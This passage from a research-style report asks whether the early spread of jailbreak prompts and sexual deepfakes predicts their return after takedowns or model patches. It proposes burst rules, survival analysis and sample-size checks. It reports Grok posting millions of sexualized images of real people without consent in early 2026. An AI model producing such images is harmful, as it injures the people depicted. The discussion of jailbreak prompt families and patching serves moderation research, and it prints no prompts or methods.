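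The size of the original stream's audience on Facebook did not indicate how often the video would be uploaded. There were about 375 uploads for every view of the original. Rosen believes the video began to circulate more widely from the link on 8chan, and adds that news coverage may have led people to look for it. Both were better warning signs than audience size, but they were outside Facebook, so a prediction based only on Facebook's own sharing data would have missed them.

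This case is also an imperfect example of a resurgence, because there was hardly any quiet period. Under the burst rule, the original stream and the many copies that followed could count as a single peak. There is little evidence from later months. Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* cites an NBC News report that more than a dozen copies were on Facebook six months after the attack. These could have been new uploads or old ones that Facebook had never found.

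A deepfake of a private person will rarely appear on television, so fewer people will alter it by accident. Rosen makes a similar point about official ISIS propaganda, which had committed followers but which mainstream media didn't rebroadcast. So the councillor's picture may be easier to block than the Christchurch video, unless somebody edits it on purpose.

### When a new picture replaces the old one

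Hash matching can't stop a picture that nobody has added to a list, and every newly generated picture starts out unlisted. The person depicted, the theme or the tool may therefore return after a takedown even if nobody re-uploads an old file.

This breaks the method that Cheng and colleagues used to measure recurrence, which depends on grouping near-identical copies. Imagine that in January, users of an image generator make 12 different fakes of the councillor, and people share each one five times on the same day. The platform removes them all. In June, somebody makes eight new fakes, and people share each one six times in a day. The result depends on how researchers group the pictures:

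| Grouping | Number of items | What the burst rule finds |
|---|---|---|
| Near-identical files | 20 | No bursts, because no picture reaches 10 shares in a day |
| Person depicted | 1 | Peaks of 60 and 48 shares, the later one a resurgence |
| Tool used | 1, covering every victim | Probably nothing visible, because her pictures are a tiny part of the total |

For the councillor, the abuse has returned. Of these methods, only grouping images by the person they depict would detect it, but that means counting new pictures as a return, as well as re-uploads. The person who made the June pictures may never have seen the January ones, in which case neither the number of saved copies nor the size of the unexposed audience explains the second burst.

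Generating new pictures each time also removes the best predictor from the Facebook study, the number of reshares per copy, because each picture has only one copy. Researchers could instead count how many different pictures of a person appeared in the first burst, or how many accounts made them, but they would have to test those features from scratch.

### The Grok images of early 2026

The largest well-documented wave of such pictures came from Grok, which has a public account on X. Making a sexual deepfake used to take four steps: finding a tool, obtaining a photo, generating the picture in private and posting it. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* explains that Grok combined these steps into one. A user could reply to someone's photo with a request, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly in the same thread.

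Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December 2025 and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. The daily average rose from about 35,000 to about 490,000. The increase began when Elon Musk, who owns X, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini.

These totals include harmless pictures, and estimates of the sexualized share vary with the definition:

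- Conger and colleagues used AI models to examine 525,000 images, then checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualized images of women.
- The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, examined a random sample of 20,000 images and estimated that 65%, or about three million, showed sexualized men, women or children.
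- Bouchaud, in *Grok Unleashed*, found that 53% of 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January showed people in minimal clothing.

Bouchaud's sample begins almost a week before Musk's post, so the sexualized share may already have been high when the number of images was still fairly low. But the sample also includes the first two days of the surge, and many of its images may come from those days.

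On 8 January, X limited image generation by Grok's X account to users who paid for certain premium features, which Conger and colleagues say significantly reduced the number of images. On 14 January (the date given in Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*), X stopped everyone from using the account to put real people in revealing clothing. Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Neither restriction covered Grok's separate app and website.

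The best later figures come from *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, which sampled public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March. Of about 50,000 conversations in which Grok made an image, roughly 3% produced non-consensual intimate imagery. Such images appeared throughout the period, in an average of about 40 sampled conversations a day. The real number was higher because the sample covered only some of Grok's conversations.

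The 65% and 3% figures measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show how much the restrictions reduced the problem. The 65% is a share of images and includes anyone in underwear or swimwear, whether or not the person was real or had consented, while the 3% is a share of conversations and counts only those in which a user asked for sexualized imagery of a real person and Grok complied. A proper comparison would need the same definition before and after the restrictions, and daily totals for the weeks in between.

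These figures show a huge burst, a restriction and then continued abuse, but no second burst. A study that looked only for peaks could classify the restrictions as a success, even though people were still making such images every week. Counts of Grok's images also miss pictures that people made with other tools and posted on X. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, says the problem there goes far beyond Grok and that X blocked research into it by the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch.

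### What the law covers

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) covers images that have been published. A platform's 48-hour removal deadline starts when the person depicted or a representative sends it a signed request with enough information to find the image and a statement that it was published without consent. The Federal Trade Commission began enforcing the removal duties on 19 May 2026, according to Mondaq.

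A deadline could make a big difference where platforms have ignored complaints. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* cites a 2024 audit in which X removed nothing within three weeks of reports of non-consensual sexual content, but quickly removed such content after copyright complaints.

But the duty to remove copies covers only identical ones, and the Act does not define "identical". On a strict reading, a cropped version of the councillor's picture would require another request, and a newly generated fake certainly would. She would have to find each one herself. Platforms may remove more than the Act requires. It protects them from liability when they remove apparently unlawful intimate images in good faith, even if an image turns out to be lawful. That reduces the legal risk of using a looser matching threshold, though people whose innocent pictures were removed would still be harmed.

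The Act also makes it a crime to knowingly publish such images, with up to two years in prison if the person depicted is an adult and three if the person is a minor. It covers threats to publish as well. It does not criminalize making an image and keeping it private, or supplying the tool used to make it.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A supplier breaks the rule if the system's purpose is to make such material, or if the system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it without significant technical changes and lacks reasonable safeguards. A user breaks the rule only by using the system to make such material.

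The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or, for companies, up to 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. The Commission has also published draft guidelines on interpreting the ban, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

| Event | US Act | EU ban on tools |
|---|---|---|
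| An identical copy is already on the same platform | The platform must make reasonable efforts to remove it after a request | Does not apply |
| Somebody uploads an identical copy months later | No explicit duty to look for it; the victim can send another request | Does not apply |
| Somebody changes the background and posts the picture again | Probably needs its own request | Does not apply if the edit makes the picture no more explicit |
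| Somebody makes a new realistic nude of the same person | Needs its own request if somebody publishes it | Prohibits using AI for this purpose and supplying tools meant for it |

The EU ban therefore does not cover the edits that can defeat hash matching. The regulation's examples of excluded edits are changing the background, adding a text heading and adjusting the contrast. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that other EU rules apply to published pictures, but that none sets a fixed deadline for removal.

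The EU ban also excludes realistic pictures of adults that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexually explicit activity. Many users asked Grok to put women in bikinis. Even if the ban had been in force in January, it would not have covered those pictures unless they were otherwise explicit. Much of the wave might therefore have been legal under this rule.

### Tools that remain available

Nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the day the EU's ban took effect, according to *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026). Together the sites had more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, including 6.3 million from the EU. *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that the tenth site, governed by Estonian law, appeared to be offline.

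Mantzarlis tested ten sites with a photorealistic picture of a person who does not exist, to avoid using anyone's photo without consent. None rejected the picture for its content, and six produced a nude for free. Because the picture showed no real person, the test can't prove that the sites would break the law. But the sites relied mainly on checkboxes and pop-up warnings about consent, which a dishonest user can click through.

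A count on a single day also can't show whether closed tools come back. A site that has never closed and one that reopened last week under a new name would both count as available. Measuring returns would require repeated checks and a way to recognize the same operator at a new address.

At least two of the sites sent users' photos to a model they labelled Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If authorities closed such a site, someone else could build a replacement around the same model. Under the EU regulation, suppliers should correct known misuse, but only through measures that are reasonable for the system, and open-source release is one factor to consider.

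Image models trained to depict one real person raise a similar problem. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* cites earlier research that found many models on the sharing platforms Hugging Face and Civitai that could produce non-consensual depictions. A platform that removes such a model could block re-uploads of the same file by matching its exact fingerprint. But anyone who still had the training photographs could use them to train another model, which would have a different fingerprint and could produce much the same pictures.

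### Signals that could still help

The number of separate uploaders is a promising early signal of whether the same file will return. Facebook memes with many copies were more likely to recur, and many copies of the Christchurch video appeared after Facebook removed the original. But Facebook published the number of uploads, not the number of accounts that made them, and some people uploaded the video repeatedly. A platform that logs blocked uploads could count these accounts even if no user ever sees the file. That count would directly measure how many people are still trying to post it, which may be more useful than a forecast from the first burst. But attempts could also stop because the uploaders moved to another platform.

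For new pictures, the identity of the target matters more. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites, chosen because they host deepfake pornography and similar material, for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found results connecting 46 of the women (about one in six) and four of the men (fewer than 1%) with such material. But only eight people had manipulated pictures of themselves online at the time, while 22 appeared on pages that linked their biography or portrait to a tool for making such pictures.

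The search covered five days in September 2026, so it shows who was a target but not whether earlier targets were more likely to become targets again. Authorities seized the website CFAKE in June, but nearly four months later Google still returned its pages for the names of ten members. A researcher who measured repeat targeting by counting search results could mistake these old results for images that had survived or returned.

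A platform could match faces instead of pictures to detect when someone is targeted again. But this would flag the councillor's campaign photos and holiday snaps as well as any new fakes. The platform would need another test to pick out the sexual images, and it would have to keep a fingerprint of her face, which she may not want.

The clearest evidence on timing concerns the availability of a tool. Grok's output rose about fourteenfold within days and fell after X limited the image editing feature to paying users. Availability alone doesn't explain the increase, because xAI had introduced the feature earlier in December and use surged only when Musk publicized it. A popular new tool also signals a risk to everyone at once, so it can't show which past victims somebody will target next.

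When a free image generator becomes popular, moderators might narrow their search by looking first for new pictures of people whom users had already targeted, much as they might search for old jailbreak prompts after a model release. The Grok figures can't show whether this would work, because they don't track the same victims from one wave to the next.

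## How the prediction could be tested

No published study seems to have used the early spread of jailbreak prompts or misuse content to predict whether they would return after a takedown or patch. *Beyond Trial-and-Error* (2024) predicts which users will leave a platform after moderators intervene, and it also surveys earlier forecasts. Those forecasts covered which posts, users or communities moderators would act against and who would evade moderation, but not what effect an intervention would have.

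### Banned users who came back

The closest study to a direct test is about people rather than content. *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* (Niverthi, Verma and Kumar, 2022) examined 8,551 Wikipedia users who opened a new account after a ban. It used logistic regression to distinguish these users from banned users with no known new account, based only on information available when the ban began.

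Behaviour before a ban can help to predict what happens after it. The model reached an AUC of 0.778 on accounts created later than those in its training data. A user's edit history alone (such as how many edits they made, on how many pages and how far apart) gave 0.724. Before the ban, the returning users had typically edited seven pages over 18 days, compared with one page over four hours for the others.

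This result supports the hypothesis less than it seems to, because edit history measures one person's commitment and a burst of sharing measures a crowd's interest. It fits better with the idea of watching suppliers. Niverthi and colleagues could also count only the returns that moderators caught, and they cite a Reddit estimate that moderators there identify only 10% of ban evaders. If Wikipedia's moderators also miss many, some users who seemed to have left had come back, and the classifier may partly predict who gets caught rather than who returns.

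### From families to a forecast

A test for prompts or pictures would take five steps:

1. Group the texts or pictures that people posted before the takedown into families.
2. Fix the date of the takedown or patch.
3. Measure each family's first burst, using nothing posted after that date.
4. Watch every family for the same length of time, say 180 days.
5. Decide which families came back, using a rule that the researchers published before they started.

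Grouping prompts into families can leak future information into the forecast. Shen and colleagues grouped their prompts after collecting a year of them, so a text from November could link two prompts from March that had little in common. A forecaster in March could not have known that those two would end up in one family. In a forecasting study, a later text should join an existing family or start a new one, but never merge two old ones. Researchers should also check some families by hand. Cheng and colleagues examined the 100 most-shared copies in each of 100 image clusters, and in 94 clusters all the copies were near-identical.

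The date of a takedown is also hard to establish from outside. A post may be missing because its author deleted it, and Truong and colleagues point out that counts of vanished comments mix such deletions with takedowns. The EU's public database of moderation decisions looks more promising, because it has separate fields for the date of the content and the date of the decision. But Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, found many inconsistencies in 353 million records from its first 100 days. X's records are hard to believe, because they date every decision to the day the content appeared and classify 99.8% of the content as "synthetic media", a category that includes AI-generated material.

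Researchers could estimate when a model was patched by running the same prompts on it every few days, several times each, and looking for a sudden fall in the success rate.

A takedown can cut a burst short, so the fairest measurements would cover the same number of days for every family, such as the first three days after the first post. Families that moderators removed sooner would need a separate analysis. However, a three-day measurement can't capture the length of the first burst, which helped to predict recurrence on Facebook.

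The 180-day window is also a compromise. More than 30% of the recurring image memes on Facebook took a month or longer to come back, so a short window would miss many returns. Even a 180-day window would miss some. For example, a Facebook meme about changing the clocks peaked when the clocks changed in spring and again in autumn, and a 180-day window that opened after the spring peak would have missed the autumn one.

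### A burst rule for small numbers

The Facebook rule's minimum of 10 reshares in a day is far too high for prompts, because almost no family of prompts would ever have a first burst, let alone a second. Even on Facebook, only 6% of the individual copies of popular images reached it. Shen and colleagues' 131 families average at most about 11 recorded posts over a year, and one of the most widely shared was posted by 40 accounts over 280 days, or about one new account a week.

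Simply dropping the minimum wouldn't work. A family with 11 posts a year averages 0.03 a day, so a single post is already far more than twice the mean, and any isolated post could count as a peak. It would be better to count posts by the week and set the minimum according to how often chance alone would produce it. If posts arrive at random at an average rate of λ a week, the chance of exactly k posts in a given week is

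P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

For 11 posts a year, λ is 11/52, or about 0.21. The table shows how many false bursts would result if all 131 families had this rate.

| Minimum posts in a week | Chance that a family reaches it at least once in a year | Families expected to reach it by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 84 |
| 3 | 7% | 9 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.5 |

A study could define a resurgence as a week in which at least four different accounts post content from the same family, after at least two weeks with no such posts. Requiring different accounts would keep one enthusiast's repeated posts from counting as a resurgence.

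Busier families would need a higher minimum. Even if interest never changed, a family with 50 posts a year would have a week with four or more posts in over half of all years. Cheng and colleagues tried stricter versions of their rule and found similar patterns. A prompt study should also try several minimums and state in advance which one is the main test.

### Families whose fate is unknown

Some families won't have returned by the time the study ends. The researchers will lose track of others before then, for example when they are expelled from a Discord server. In both cases the outcome is censored, meaning the researchers know only that the family had not returned by a certain day. Counting all these families as gone for good would make returns look too rare, while leaving them out would make returns look too common.

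*Survival analysis* avoids both errors by accounting for how long each item was observed. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) applies it to articles that cite a paper after its retraction. Timing starts once the citation is in the article and the retraction is official, and stops when editors add a warning or remove the citation for good. Citations still uncorrected when the study ends contribute the days up to then. For a deepfake, timing would start when the platform had removed every copy it could find, and stop at the first resurgence.

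Patches complicate the analysis because a prompt that no longer works may never come back, which is different from researchers losing track of it. Statisticians call a patch a *competing event* because it prevents the event under study or changes its chance of happening. In this invented example, moderators remove 100 prompt families. To keep the arithmetic simple, all patches and losses occur at the end of a month, and a patched prompt never returns.

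| Month after takedown | Families under observation at the start | Returned | Patched | Lost from view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | 60 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| 3 | 40 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The raw return rate is 20% (20 of 100 families). This is too low, because some of the lost families probably returned unseen.

If researchers treat patched families as lost from view, they can estimate the rate of return from the families still under observation. In each month, 90% of those families did not return, so the share without a return after three months is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, and the estimated rate of return is 27%. This estimates how many families would return if none were patched, and it's right only if the patched families would otherwise have returned as often as the rest. That assumption is doubtful because developers may patch the most effective prompts first.

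The alternative is to count a patch as a separate outcome. After the first month, 70% of the families have neither returned nor been blocked by a patch. A tenth of that 70% returns in the second month, which adds 7 percentage points to the first month's 10. By the third month, only 51% can still return (70% × 44/60), and a tenth of those do, which adds 5 points. The total is 22%, the figure a moderator needs to estimate how many families will return.

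Since people may go on sharing a patched prompt, researchers should keep watching after a patch and report those returns separately.

To test whether first bursts matter, the researchers would let the daily rate of return depend on them:

rate on day t = common rate on day t × e^(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Each x is a feature of the first burst, and the matching b measures its effect on the rate of return. Suppose x₁ is the number of accounts that posted the family in the first three days and b₁ is 0.1. Each extra account would then multiply the rate of return by about 1.11, and ten extra accounts would multiply it by about 2.7. A second equation of the same kind would describe the rate of patching.

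### What to compare removed items with

Platforms tend to remove items that have already been shared widely. If nearly all the families in a study had large first bursts, the study might find no link between burst size and return simply because the sizes barely differed.

Collection has to begin before the takedowns, because starting late can make the selection bias worse. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Content Moderation Survivor Bias* explains that old data from a moderated platform look cleaner than the platform was, because moderators have since removed some of the spam and fake activity. A study that began with content still online would miss many of the families it was supposed to follow.

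Testing whether a takedown breaks the link between early bursts and later ones requires a comparison with families that stayed up, though ranking removed families by their risk of return does not. A prompt study could compare families of the same age and size within one forum, much as Goldstein and colleagues compared posts on the same Facebook page. Niverthi and colleagues compared users banned within a week of one another, which guards against the effects of seasons or policy changes.

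However, moderators may have left a family up because it was harmless or because nobody cared about it, and either could affect its chance of returning. Families that moderators removed later make a better comparison, since moderators decided that those broke the rules too. Suppose a forum deletes family A on day 10 and family B on day 40. Researchers could compare A with B between those days, while B is still online, but not after day 40. They would also need to check that sharing of the two families had been similar up to day 10, because moderators may have missed B at first because it was shared less.

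### Simple rules to beat

These are the obvious simple rules for a classifier to beat:

| Rule | Reason it might work | Precaution in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the oldest families | They have already lasted | Measure age only up to the takedown |
| Watch families with many copies | More people may have saved one | Also count the accounts that made them |
| Watch families with persistent authors | The authors may post again | Judge persistence only by earlier activity |
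| Search after a model release | Old prompts may work again | Allow for how often companies release models |
| Watch families that have returned before | Past returns may predict later ones | Count only returns before the takedown |

The precaution about authors is easy to overlook. Shen and colleagues needed a full year of data to identify their 28 persistent accounts, so nobody could have known in the spring of 2023 which accounts would last.

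Facebook data support the rule about past returns. Of the image memes new in 2014, 40% had a second burst, but once a meme had recurred, its chance of recurring again was about 60%. This may be because some memes are more appealing from the start, but a moderator could use the pattern whatever the cause.

The researchers would make one forecast from these rules and a second that added the features of the first burst. If the second forecast's AUC was barely higher, early bursts would be of little practical use, even if they predicted returns better than chance by themselves. Both forecasts would include the number of copies, which is one of the rules and also one of the hypothesis's features. If that count alone did as well as the full classifier, the hypothesis would gain support, but moderators wouldn't need the classifier.

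Researchers would have to test both forecasts on new families from a later period. All the variants of a family must be in the same dataset, either training or test, because otherwise a classifier could learn what happened to one variant and appear to predict it for another. The outcomes of the training families must also be known before the test period begins. With a 180-day window, the whole test would take about two years. Researchers could train on families that moderators removed in the first half of 2027, wait until the end of the year for the outcomes, and then test on new families in 2028 on the same schedule.

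The test data should include every removed family, so that the share of alarms that are correct matches what a moderator would see at the real base rate. Niverthi and colleagues came close by keeping about 120 non-returning users for each returning one.

### How many returns the test needs

The 76 prompts from the JailbreakChat website, which Piet and colleagues reconstructed from archived votes, might seem enough for a first test. Suppose that 30 of them returned and that a classifier achieved an AUC of 0.75. A common approximation for the standard error, which measures how much the result would vary from one sample to another, is

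SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(A/(2 − A) − A²) + (n − 1)(2A²/(1 + A) − A²)] / (m × n)

Here A is the AUC, m is the number of families that returned and n is the number that did not. For this example, the standard error is about 0.06. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the AUC, from 0.63 to 0.87. The classifier could therefore be only slightly better than guessing or nearly as good as the best one for Facebook memes.

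| Families | Families that returned | Standard error | 95% interval for an AUC of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76 | 30 | 0.06 | 0.63 to 0.87 |
| 131 | 13 | 0.08 | 0.59 to 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.04 | 0.67 to 0.83 |
| 760 | 300 | 0.02 | 0.71 to 0.79 |

A study's precision depends more on the number of returns than on the number of families. A study of 1,000 families in which 50 returned would be less precise than one of 760 families in which 300 returned. If returns are rare, researchers will need to follow several thousand families.

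The Wikipedia forecast may have the same weakness. Its test set contained 2,555 accounts, and at the stated ratio of 1 to 120, only about 21 of them belonged to users who came back. The interval for its AUC of 0.778 would then run from about 0.66 to 0.90. (The last fifth of the returning users, which the researchers set aside for testing, should have been about 1,700 people, so the published figures are hard to reconcile.)

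A small number of returns also limits how many features researchers can test. Cheng and colleagues used 26 features for the image memes, but with only 30 returns, a classifier using that many could easily find coincidental patterns. A first study of prompts should choose two or three features in advance, such as the number of accounts and the steepness of the rise.

### Who holds the records

Researchers can already download far more prompts than this test would need, but the biggest collection, the public dataset that accompanies *SoK*, has no dates. Its five columns contain the system's instructions, the user's prompt, whether that prompt is a jailbreak, its source and its tactic. Researchers could use the dataset to recognize an old prompt, but not to find out when people shared it.

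The records of platforms and AI developers contain the dates needed for this test. Piet and colleagues wanted to test their detectors on developers' records of real use but concluded that privacy restrictions made this infeasible.

Outsiders have also lost some of their access to platform data. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) reports that X withdrew its free research interface in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, a year later. Trujillo and colleagues note that Reddit severely restricted access in 2023. *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (Gardener, 2026) reports that a UK expert taskforce concluded in September 2026 that researchers still face significant barriers.

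The most promising legal route to the data is the EU's Digital Services Act. It requires the largest platforms and search engines to give researchers access to public data, and it lets vetted researchers apply for non-public data. Reddit and ChatGPT came under these rules on 31 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they had until the end of November to comply.

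For ChatGPT, the rules apply to the search function. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes search users as only part of ChatGPT's total users. Researchers might therefore have no right to records of jailbreak attempts in ordinary conversations.

National regulators had received 49 applications for vetted access by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Four months later they had approved none, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a report on a conference talk.

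Applicants can be based outside the EU, but they must work at a research institution, have no commercial interests in the project and meet strict data security standards. They must also study a systemic risk to the EU. Illegal content counts as one, so a study of sexual deepfakes should qualify more easily than one of jailbreak prompts, whose text may not be illegal in itself. Researchers must apply separately for each platform, which would slow any attempt to follow a family from one site to another. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, explains that they must first check whether public data would be enough. It wouldn't be for this test, because removed posts are no longer public.

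The platform could use hash matching to group copies into numbered families. For each family, researchers would need only its number, the dates of posts and removals, the number of accounts involved and the number of blocked uploads, so their application would not need to ask for the harmful material itself.

### Publishing the data without reviving the material

Researchers usually publish their data so that others can check the results. Piet and colleagues released their jailbreak prompts, arguing that the techniques were already public and that the benefits outweighed the risks. This argument is reasonable for data meant to improve filters.

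Publishing a forgotten prompt could also help bring it back. If the researchers released the prompts before the observation window ended, they might cause some of the returns they were counting. They could instead publish the dates, counts and family numbers, and share the text only with people who had a good reason to see it. They could also warn developers privately about prompts that still work. Shen and colleagues did this with five organizations, but only one had acknowledged the warning by the time they submitted their paper.

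Pictures of real people should stay private even after the study ends. Detailed data can also identify a victim. If a dataset showed that a set of related fakes first appeared in a small town's forum on a particular day, local people might work out that they depicted a particular councillor. The published dates and places would have to be vague enough to prevent that, even if this made the results harder for others to check.
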